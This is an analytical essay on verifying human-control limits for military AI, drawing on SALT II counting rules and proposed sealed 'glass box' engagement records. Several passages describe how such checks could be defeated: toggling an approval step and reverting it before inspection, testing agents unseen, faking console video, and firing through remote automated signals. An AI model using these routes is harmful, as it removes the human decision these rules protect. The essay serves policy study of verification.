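# Turning limits on AI autonomy into limits that outsiders can check

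## Why a limit on autonomy is hard to check from outside

An autonomy cap is a rule that limits what an AI system may decide or do without a human decision. In November 2026, the United States and China appeared to reach an understanding on one for their armed forces. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, amid disputes that included US restrictions on advanced AI chips (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

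Bessent described the limit in ways that differ in scope. In the Reuters account of his interview, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and elsewhere that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Picking which trucks go to which depot and firing one interceptor at one drone are both military decisions, so the wording about "any" decision covers them, but the wording about major operations probably doesn't. "Involved" is also vague, because it arguably describes an officer who only switched the system on that morning as well as one who approves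 every strike.

The Chinese account is less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government posted on its website on the day of the meeting, quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His remark is about AI in general. The one agreement Xinhua reports is an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It does not report human control of AI as agreed and does not mention military decisions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's version.

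Bessent mentioned no way to check compliance, and nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The closest thing to a way to check compliance dates from the presidents' previous summit, in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for serious incidents, but adds that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Such a channel may help in a crisis, but it carries only what a government chooses to send, and a government that had secretly let a weapon fire on its own would have no reason to disclose it.

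Two years earlier, in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had already affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower than the Shenzhen understanding but better documented, since both governments included it in their own summaries of the meeting. It too came without verification, meaning the gathering and judging of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. It may not have needed any, because the decision to use nuclear weapons almost never arises, very few people can make it, and no leader has an obvious wish to hand it to software.

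The broader Shenzhen wording covers decisions that armies make thousands of times a day. Human approval takes time, so a side that drops it while its rival keeps it may be able to shoot first. Each government therefore has a motive to break the rule and good reason to suspect the other of breaking it. The two governments also distrust each other. In the same interview, AsiaOne reported, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said the US lead in AI was the best defense against them.

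### The parts of an AI system

What could an inspector look at? That depends on what an AI system consists of, and the vocabulary is worth setting out once.

A *model* is a large file of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, an image, a radar track) into an output. *Training* sets the parameters. Computers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve the outputs. *Fine-tuning* is a much shorter round of training that gives a finished model a new skill or changes its behavior. *Inference* is running the trained model to produce outputs.

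Training and inference both come down to arithmetic. Engineers count it in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations, and give the speed of a chip in *FLOP/s*, operations per second. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations per parameter for every token of data (a token is a word or a piece of one) and inference at about two operations per parameter for every token. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

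- Training takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and running at 40% of it, would need a little over 17 days.
- An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or half a second's work for one such chip at the same 40%.

The training run uses thirty billion times as much computation as the answer. It occupies a building full of equipment for weeks, so outsiders have some hope of noticing it. An order to open fire would be harder to notice, because it might be only twenty tokens long.

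A model on its own only produces outputs. To let it act, a developer wraps it in a *scaffold*, ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. If the model outputs a request to search a database, for example, the scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal in this way, using tools over many steps with little human direction.

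Inspectors can also use two tools from computer security, hashes and attestations. A *hash* is a short code computed from data, and changing any bit of the data changes the code. If a developer gives an inspector the hash of a model file today and the file itself next year, the inspector can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same file. An *attestation* is a signed statement from protected hardware that identifies the software running on a machine. If the hardware is sound, a distant inspector can check the software without taking the machine owner's word for it.

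### Where the autonomy sits

Suppose an army has an agent that reads sensor data, picks targets and drafts orders to fire. The scaffold has an approval step that shows each order on an officer's screen and transmits it only if the officer presses a key. This arrangement complies with a rule that humans must approve every order.

Now an engineer changes one setting so that the scaffold transmits orders at once. This puts the army in breach, but almost everything an outsider might examine stays the same. The model file has the same hash, the chips do the same arithmetic at the same speed, and the building draws the same power. Even the wording of the radioed orders may be identical. The engineer can also change the setting back before an inspector arrives. On a weapon, too, switching from human-approved to autonomous fire can require only a software change.

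The limit can be breached without changing the software, so an inspector with a full copy of the code would still see a working approval step. If a single officer has to approve 400 orders an hour, that leaves nine seconds for each, which is little more than the time needed to press a key. Whether a human is still deciding depends on the officer's workload, training and instructions, and on what happens to officers who refuse too often.

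Autonomy depends on the whole arrangement of a model, a scaffold, a set of permissions and the people around them. The same model on the same chips can be part of an arrangement that follows the rule or one that breaks it, so inspecting the model alone can't show whether it is operating autonomously.

Limits on missiles are much easier to check than limits on autonomy. A long-range missile is large, comes out of a factory and takes months to build, so a state cannot quickly make copies. It sits in a silo that a satellite can photograph, and it stays there unless someone makes a visible effort to move or destroy it. A photograph of the silo does not show how many warheads the missile carries, but the inspector at least has an object to count. Autonomy gives an inspector nothing comparable to count, and an assessment of it could be out of date within a day.

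### Places to attach a rule

When governments cannot observe the property that concerns them, they can set a proxy limit, which is a rule on something they can observe instead. There are several places to put a proxy limit on AI.

*Records of use* are closest to the human decision. They are logs of who ordered or approved what, and when, and perhaps how much computation went into each output. Next closest is the *running configuration*, meaning the model, tools and approval rules active on a machine at a given moment. Both bear directly on autonomy, but both are on the inspected party's own computers, where that party can edit or replace them unless something prevents it.

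A rule can also apply earlier in a system's life. Regulators might restrict training, for example by forbidding the kinds that turn a model into a capable agent, or they might cap test results, barring any model that completes long tasks unaided. These rules cover what a model could do in a suitable arrangement but don't specify which arrangement it is in.

The outermost layer to check is *chips and facilities*. Chips are physical, expensive and countable, and a large data center shows up in satellite images and on the power grid, although a determined state may try to build one in secret. But a data center running a thousand agents looks much the same whether or not anyone supervises them.

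The things outsiders can see most easily tend to provide the least evidence of whether a human is deciding. To get evidence closer to the decision, inspectors usually have to rely more on the inspected party's cooperation, or on hardware and cryptography that make its records hard to fake.

### How a substitute rule goes wrong

A hypothetical example shows what states can lose by replacing a limit on autonomy with one that outsiders can check. Two states want the rule "no AI may send an order without human approval". Neither will let the other watch its command posts, so they agree instead that no army may run a model with more than 100 billion parameters in its command network. Inspectors can check this on the servers they visit, because more parameters make a bigger file.

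Suppose an army has ten AI systems, and three of them send orders without approval, which the original rule forbids. Four of the ten run on models above the size limit, but only one of those four sends orders without approval. When the army complies with the size limit by switching off all four, it loses one offender and three harmless systems, which might be a translator, a program that summarizes maintenance manuals, and a planner whose every order went to an officer first. The other two offenders run on small models, so they can legally keep operating.

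A proxy limit is *under-inclusive* when it allows cases that the original rule was meant to forbid, such as the two small systems that still send orders. It is *over-inclusive* when it forbids cases that the original rule was meant to allow, such as the translator. The size limit is both, which is common. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because size is not what the two states were worried about. A lower limit would catch more offending systems but also ban more harmless ones, and a higher limit would allow more of both.

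A limit on model size also becomes less reliable over time. Once it is in force, an army that wants a system to issue orders without approval will build its next one on a small model. A proxy may track the hidden property quite well when negotiators choose it and then stop doing so, because the parties now have a reason to weaken the link between the two. How fast that happens depends on how hard the rule is to get around. If small models were very bad at command, the size limit would stay useful for years.

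It would be unfair, all the same, to judge the size limit against a perfectly enforced approval rule, which the two states never had on offer. Their alternative was an approval rule with exactly the right scope that either army could break unseen. Against that, a crude limit that reliably removes one offender in three may be an improvement, or it may be a poor trade for three useful systems and a false sense of security. The answer turns on the details of the particular limit, and three questions bring most of them out:

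- **What does the inspector see?** This includes who produces the evidence, whether the inspected party could fake it, and how long it stays true after the inspector goes home.
- **What slips through?** Some forbidden uses fall outside the proxy from the start. Others move outside once people have a reason to move them, or run on machines that no inspector knows about.
- **What does the limit block needlessly?** A state that loses many harmless and valuable systems has a reason to refuse the agreement, to bargain for exceptions, or to leave later. Over-inclusion can therefore wear away a limit that inspectors have no trouble checking.

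## How the SALT II treaty turned hidden weapon properties into visible ones

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They wanted to limit nuclear weapons by what the weapons could do, but much of that was hidden inside a missile or an aircraft. The second round of their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on June 18, 1979. Neither country ratified it, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

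The treaty covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land, ballistic missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. The full text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, contains four main ceilings, each inside the one before:

- 2,250 missile launchers and heavy bombers in all, from 1981 (2,400 until then)
- 1,320 launchers of missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles
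- 1,200 launchers of missiles with MIRVs
- 820 launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) let a single missile send warheads to separate targets. One missile could then threaten several enemy silos, so negotiators cared more about MIRVs than about the number of missiles.

Each side monitored the other from a distance, using satellites, radars and stations that picked up radio signals. The treaty called these "national technical means", and no inspectors visited bases. Satellites could count silos and bombers, but not the weapons inside them. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, had limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads, which the Congressional Research Service (1982) attributed partly to what each side could monitor.

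### Counting missiles by type

SALT II's negotiators dealt with the warhead problem by counting missiles by type instead of by what each one carried. Once either side had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), every missile of that type counted as having MIRVs, even if it carried only one warhead. The treaty extended the rule to silos because they are visible from satellites and the missiles inside them are not. If one launcher of a type had held or fired a missile with MIRVs, all launchers of that type counted toward the ceilings, except those at test ranges.

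The evidence therefore came from flight tests. An ICBM test is hard to hide, since a large rocket flies thousands of kilometers and releases objects that radar can follow. The missile also radios measurements, called telemetry, back to its engineers, and the other side can often pick them up. The treaty banned deliberate concealment during tests and banned encrypting telemetry when this impeded verification. That condition was awkward to enforce because a government that complained would have to reveal which signals it relied on. General Edward Rowny, who represented the US military chiefs at the talks, called the provision a "Catch 22" in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

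In a closed hearing in November 1977, Senator John Glenn asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance whether a state could cheat by testing a missile with a few warheads and deploying it with many (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). A missile might release four or five warheads in front of American sensors, Glenn said, while its dispenser had room for 50 or 75. Vance answered that using an untested system would be a terrible risk. The type rule depends on Vance being right. If he is, a state that wants a multiple-warhead missile it can trust has to flight-test one, and the other side will be watching the test.

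The final text narrowed Glenn's gap in three ways. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had tested on that type by May 1979, which meant ten for the largest Soviet missile. A missile in a test could not make more release maneuvers than that number, even if it released nothing, so engineers could not practice releasing extra warheads without carrying them. If an existing type of ICBM carried one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the missile's payload, which left less capacity for extra warheads.

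Spare missiles were a larger gap, because the ceilings applied to launchers. *Alarming Soviet Developments*, a 1980 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, described Soviet crews moving actual hardware to practice reloading as many as forty silos. The treaty prohibited extra missiles at launch sites and systems for rapid reloading, but a missile in a distant warehouse did not count toward any of the four ceilings.

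### What the type rule cost at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The rule's overcounting was clearest at two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. In the autumn of 1976 Fred Iklé, the head of the US arms control agency, told Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the fields had 180 launchers between them. All 180 were the type American analysts associated with the SS-19, a missile with MIRVs. But some held the SS-11, an older missile without them, and US intelligence had "no hard evidence on the mix". Soviet negotiators said that most of the missiles had no MIRVs, and wanted the two fields treated as a special case.

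Carter asked for all 180 to count. At a meeting in September 1977, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the question "artificially contrived" because, in his view, American satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible differences. He then agreed to include every launcher in both fields under the ceiling of 820, and described the decision as quite painful. He made clear that Moscow had been persuaded partly by Carter's assurance that the treaty would not separately restrict MIRVs on the heaviest Soviet missiles.

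If most of the 180 silos held missiles without MIRVs, the rule miscounted at least 91 of them. The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* reported 120 SS-11 launchers at the two fields in October 1972. If those 120 still held SS-11s when the treaty was signed, the overcount was nearly 15% of the 820 the Soviet Union was allowed, though the mix may have changed by then.

The Soviet Union did not have to scrap anything as a result. In June 1979 it declared 608 launchers of ICBMs with MIRVs, 212 below the ceiling. Under the agreed rule, that figure should include all 180. The Soviet Union gave up room to deploy more such missiles later, and the United States got a number it could rely on even if every doubtful silo held an SS-19.

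Perversely, the rule also gave Moscow no reason to keep its older missiles in these silos. The silos already counted as having MIRVs, so installing them used up no more of the ceiling. The United States could accept this because it had assumed from the start that the silos held MIRVs.

Elsewhere the negotiators added specific provisions to avoid counting too many launchers. They exempted 177 partly dismantled American launchers that would otherwise have counted. They also agreed that any launcher built or converted after the treaty took effect must show from the outside whether it was for missiles with MIRVs, so that nobody would have to repeat the argument over the two fields. For the SS-16 ICBM, they accepted a much blunter rule. Glenn had pointed out that the Soviets could turn the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty, into an SS-16 by adding a third stage. The Soviet Union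 agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, or even to produce its third stage.

### Making aircraft look like what they do

Counting by type worked less well for aircraft, because air forces use the same airframe for different jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type, as tankers to refuel other planes. A pure type rule would have counted all 31 as bombers.

The negotiators' solution was the "functionally related observable difference", a visible feature that indicated whether an aircraft could perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify the feature by national technical means. An aircraft with a suitable difference was not counted. A lack of bomb bay doors might qualify, because turning such a tanker back into a bomber would take work on the airframe. A painted stripe would not, because it has nothing to do with dropping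 bombs and a crew could add or remove it overnight. The Soviet Union promised to give its 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force.

This gives an inspector better evidence than a declaration does, and the evidence remains valid for about as long as a refit would take. It also restricts the owner very little, since the owner keeps the tankers and pays only for the alterations. The remaining risk is that an air force could secretly convert some tankers into bombers indoors. They would have to come out eventually, though, and the treaty counted a converted bomber as soon as it left the workshop.

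Cruise missiles were harder to verify. Glenn asked Vance how anyone would know which bombers carried them, since "they look the same as any other". The treaty set a weaker test for existing types of heavy bomber. A B-52 without long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from a B-52 with them, and the difference did not need to be related to carrying missiles. This made compliance cheaper, but such a difference is closer to a label, and an inspector who sees it learns mainly what the owner says about the aircraft.

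### The Backfire assurances

The two sides could not agree on the role of one aircraft, the Soviet Tu-22M, which Americans called Backfire. Moscow said it was a medium-range bomber. Rowny and other American critics considered it an intercontinental one, which would have put it under the treaty's ceilings. A photograph could not settle this, because a bomber's range depends on its load, speed and altitude, and on whether it refuels on the way.

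A paper in the Ford Library lists options that officials under President Gerald Ford considered for the Backfire bomber. They included counting it with the other bombers, giving it a separate limit of 300, and setting no numerical limit but adding other restrictions. The final arrangement was close to the last option. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give Backfire the ability to strike US territory, whether by extending its radius of action, by in-flight refueling or in any other way. The Soviet Union would also not raise the production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments.

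Intelligence agencies can estimate a production rate by watching the factory and counting aircraft at airfields over several years, but the rate does not show how far the aircraft can fly. At 30 a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more Backfires between the signing and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it declared in 1979. If the American critics were right about the aircraft, all of those would have been heavy bombers not counted under the treaty's ceilings. The promise about refueling was even weaker, since an air force that did not want to be caught training for it could fit the equipment and wait for a war.

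The assurances blocked almost nothing the Soviet Union wanted, which is presumably why it could accept them. Unlike the over-inclusive rule for missiles, they covered too little, and they proved hard to defend in Washington. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* reported in 1978 that critics feared negotiators in a hurry would downplay the aircraft. Stephen Croker, in a study from the years of the treaty debate, described Backfire as one of the most popular issues among opponents of SALT II.

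### How much doubt a government will accept

In a February 1978 report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearings, the Carter administration called the planned treaty "adequately verifiable". The report conceded that some cheating might go undetected, but said the United States would discover any cheating that could alter the strategic balance in time to respond. It added that a slightly less than 50% chance of detection gives the monitoring side low confidence, but would probably look like a high risk to a Soviet planner thinking of cheating.

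Technical evidence can estimate a chance like that, but it can't determine whether the chance is good enough. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a seismologist. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept and how much spying the inspections would allow. The two sides had other disagreements too, so this one may not have been what prevented a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that would have required inspectors.

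More access can also reduce over-inclusion. New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, let inspectors check the number of warheads on individual missiles, so the two sides could count the warheads actually deployed. Wan, Tefera and colleagues note in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor in sight. Nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined had no oversight of any kind.

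### A type rule for AI

Under an equivalent rule for AI, if anyone had ever tested a type of model as an agent, every copy of that type would count as an agent, whatever scaffold it was running in. Inspectors would no longer need to know whether an engineer had switched off an approval step, because the model would count either way.

The rule would cover far too much. Developers routinely try out new general-purpose models on agent tasks, so nearly every capable model would count as an agent, including one that an army used only for translation. The perverse effect from the missile fields would also return and do more damage. SALT II was meant to cap a number, and the cap held even if every doubtful silo was full of MIRVs. An autonomy cap is meant to keep a human in the decision, but if an army's command system counts as an agent whether or not an officer approves its orders, the army gains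 nothing under the rule by keeping that officer.

Negotiators would also have to define a type. SALT II treated an ICBM as a new type if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload differed by more than 5% from existing ones, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. AI models have no natural equivalent of that 5% margin. A type defined by the hash of a model's file would exclude a copy that someone had fine-tuned for an afternoon. The rule would have to cover models derived from the original, and inspectors would need some way to identify them.

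But the main condition missing for AI agents is a visible test. A flight test needs a rocket, a range and a long stretch of open sky, whereas an agent test (described in a later section) needs a model, a scaffold and some computers, and looks like any other inference from outside the building. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model that a company sells to the public, but not on one that an army keeps to itself. Vance was probably right that no army wants to depend on a system it has never tried, but an army can test an agent many times without anyone else knowing.

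SALT II's cruise missile rules show that a type rule is hard to verify when tests reveal too little. Any cruise missile type that had flown more than 600 kilometers in a test counted as long-range. But a cruise missile's range and warhead cannot be reliably worked out from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft that carries it, as Robert O'Neill wrote in his introduction to Huisken's monograph on these weapons. A state could hide a missile's full range by stopping its tests early. Vance told the senators that limits on cruise missiles would be harder to verify than limits on the number of missiles with MIRVs.

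## Sealed records of who ordered a weapon to fire

An army can test an autonomous weapon in secret, but each shot the weapon fires in a war happens at a particular time and hits something. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes checking for human control at that moment. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wants a treaty against weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

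Gubrud and Altmann started with a weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself, then waits for a human to order it to fire. A software switch could let it fire without that order, and even an ordinary remote-controlled drone with good sensors might need only a new program to operate autonomously. To verify a ban in advance, inspectors would have to show that no autonomous option exists anywhere in the code. Gubrud and Altmann considered this virtually impossible and far too intrusive for any army to accept.

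A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But it would be far too broad, because it would forbid every armed drone that a human pilots from the ground. About 40 countries own armed drones and won't give them up any time soon, as Altmann noted in *Verification Is Possible* (2024), a later version of the proposal.

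*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) explains the shift from verifying what a weapon can do to verifying how an army uses it. The paper argues that a ban on autonomous weapons as such may be impractical to verify, but that a requirement that an accountable human decide on each use of force may be practical to verify. The requirement also shifts the burden of proof to the army, which has to produce evidence of a human command for every attack, so inspectors no longer have to search for a hidden capability.

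### The record and its seal

A recorder at the operator's console stores what the operator saw on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands that the console received. It also stores codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which might be stored on physical keys that the weapon needs to work. The stretch of data that ends with the commands to select and attack the target becomes the record of that engagement, and the army keeps it.

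A second device on the console, the "glass box", stores a hash of the record and the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann called the hash and the time together a "use of force identifier". The box is "glass" because anyone can study its hardware and software.

The weapon also carries a glass box, which detects when a missile launches or a gun fires and stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data. Right after the engagement, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's box stores that too. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the identifiers into a central store. They see no video or tactical details. If someone later questions an attack, the organization asks the state for the full record, hashes it, and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

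Here is an invented engagement, in which a drone destroys a truck:

- **14:02:10.0** The operator marks the truck as the target.
- **14:02:31.4** The operator presses the fire control. The console's glass box stores this time and the hash of the record.
- **14:02:32.1** The missile launches. The weapon's glass box stores this time and a hash of the weapon's data.
- **14:02:32.6** The console's identifier reaches the weapon, and the weapon's box stores it.

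The command came 0.7 seconds before the launch, so it could have caused the launch. The identifier in the weapon's box shows that this drone was in contact with this console.

Now suppose that the drone's software fires on its own at 14:02:29.0. The operator sees the launch and presses the control at 14:02:31.4 to cover for it. The weapon's time stamp is 2.4 seconds earlier than the command's, so the command can't have caused the launch. If the operator does nothing, the weapon's box records a shot with no command. The army can't alter either record later to hide this unless it can tamper with the boxes.

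The comparison depends on accurate clocks. If the weapon's clock ran one second slow in the innocent case, its box would record the launch at 14:02:31.1, before the command. Inspectors would have to check the clocks and allow a margin of error, so they could miss a weapon that fired before the command by less than that margin.

A thief who stole the central store could tell from the time stamps how often an army had fired and when. Gubrud and Altmann thought the thief would get only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, suggest sending such data in daily or weekly bundles, or in a constant stream, so that the traffic doesn't reveal how many devices an army is operating.

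### Weapons that do not come back

Altmann's 2024 version keeps the basic design and adds rules for disclosure. The army would hand over records once they no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. The treaty organization could pick engagements at random or in response to suspicions. Reasons for suspicion would include a reaction that seems too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than an army could plausibly have operators for.

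Altmann also considered weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, which leave no glass box for inspectors to examine. Such a weapon would send its data to the control station just before impact, and the station would compute and store both hashes. This makes the evidence considerably weaker, because both time stamps come from equipment at one station that the army controls, whereas in the truck example they came from separate devices. He acknowledged that the rules for these weapons still need work, and that nobody has yet systematically studied how states might cheat.

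The scheme also needs a treaty organization, and there is none. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after Russia blocked formal negotiations, 128 countries agreed to keep talking about autonomous weapons until 2028. Opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, weakened the agreement and left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Altmann suggests that states could start without a treaty by giving their hashes to an intermediary they trust. Two governments with an informal understanding, like the one Bessent described after Shenzhen, could in principle do this on their own.

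### Inspecting the path to the trigger

Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, returned to the idea of inspecting weapons in advance. Because a drone has separate subsystems for navigation, fuel, communications and firing, inspectors could open only the firing subsystem and trace where its instructions come from. They would leave everything else closed and assume that it contained AI. Earlier writers, Mittelsteadt argued, had treated a weapon's software as a single block that inspectors would have to read in full.

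The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from a transparent part of the system under human control. A short program between the closed and transparent parts could enforce this. For example, it might let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not an order to fire.

Mittelsteadt also described a quicker check, in which inspectors only look for AI chips. If the firing subsystem has none, and nothing connects it to a subsystem that does, AI probably doesn't control it. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously. Mittelsteadt was more cautious about small drones, because ordinary processors can also run AI, though more slowly. His caution seems right, since Kallenborn himself mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. Finding an AI chip proves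 little, because a drone may use one to steer toward a target that a human chose.

Mittelsteadt looked for ways to keep an inspection's results from going out of date. Inspectors could hash the approved code and check it on their next visit, or a device on the weapon could hash the code at intervals and broadcast the result. The second method is similar to attestation, which a later section covers for civilian agents. Alternatively, a sensor could monitor the faint electromagnetic emissions of the weapon's electronics and send an alert when they depart from their usual pattern. In one study that Mittelsteadt cites, nearly the same method detected malware more than 99% of the time. Detection would be harder on a drone at war, because jammers, power lines and aging circuits all affect the signal.

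Hashes and emissions both show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. A routine security patch would set off the same alarm as a switch to autonomous fire. If an army updates its drones every week, inspectors will either reinspect them constantly or start ignoring the alarms.

Harack and colleagues point out that a remote automated system could also send a weapon the signal to fire. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with the drone, because its instructions do come from outside. The drone would at least have to stay in contact with that system, which limits its range and makes it easier to jam. Gubrud and Altmann's recorder addresses this problem better, because it films the console and the operator's hands.

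### What a valid record leaves open

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An army could have software issue the command and feed the recorder a fake video of a hand pressing the control. In 2013 it would have been hard to produce, within seconds, a video that matched the events on the screen, but modern video generators make this easier. Gubrud and Altmann wrote that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aimed for evidence that would be hard to forge.

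An army may not need to forge the record, though. An officer who has nine seconds for each order, as in the earlier example, can give it without judging the target and still leave a genuine record with time stamps in the correct sequence.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine. In two simulated drone campaigns, one with 135 participants and one online with 423, each participant saw a series of eight images for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each image marked it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

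When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible. In the second experiment, their accuracy fell from 65.0% on first answers to 41.3% after the robot disagreed, which is worse than guessing. Holbrook and colleagues caution that the task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

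Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin studied people closer to the job in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a series of aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile within 7 or 10 seconds. The cadets then got advice, described to them as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education, drawn from the 9,000 people who had done the same task for Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

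In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% when they counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Both groups made the opposite mistake much more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials.

The two studies measure slightly different things, but even the civilians in the second deferred to the machine far less often than Holbrook's participants did. Training can't explain that difference. A likelier reason is that people in the aircraft study could compare the wings and tail on the screen with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. Human approval seems to be worth more when the human has something to check the machine against.

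Sealed records can provide some evidence of whether an officer judged the target or just deferred to the machine. They include what was on the screen, so a reviewer can see whether the officer had a clear picture of a truck or just a box labeled "hostile", and whether the officer looked at it for 20 seconds or two. This is better evidence than the officer's own account. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave reasons of their own. But people who had deferred to the robot might well have given similar reasons.

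But the scheme seals a record only when a weapon fires. An officer who approves all 400 recommendations leaves the same kind of records as one who approves 400 out of 900, although the second is much more likely to be exercising judgment. A treaty could fix this by requiring armies to seal every recommendation, including those officers reject. Armies would then have to store and eventually disclose much more data.

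Gubrud and Altmann wanted to close the gap by requiring commanders to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or even preprocessed data. Taken literally, this standard would forbid much of what armies now do with human approval. Kahn and colleagues write that the US military reportedly used an AI system called Maven in its war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. An army that depends on such a system is unlikely to sign a treaty that rules it out. More armies might sign a treaty with a looser standard, but that treaty would also permit more of the nominal approval that the record can't expose.

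### Unregistered weapons, missing records and jammed links

The boxes provide no evidence about weapons that lack them. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and expected that a large program would be hard to hide because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing. Gubrud added that national intelligence agencies should detect any program big enough to pose a strategic threat. This is plausible for new types of aircraft or large swarms. But if an army already flies a drone by remote control, an observer might see every test flight without learning whether anyone was steering.

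Kallenborn looks for evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's cooperation. Sensors might catch reactions too fast for a human, and investigators can examine wreckage. A drone with no way of receiving remote commands very probably chose its own targets or followed a preset route. Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones and lost a great many, so investigators would have plenty of wrecks. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

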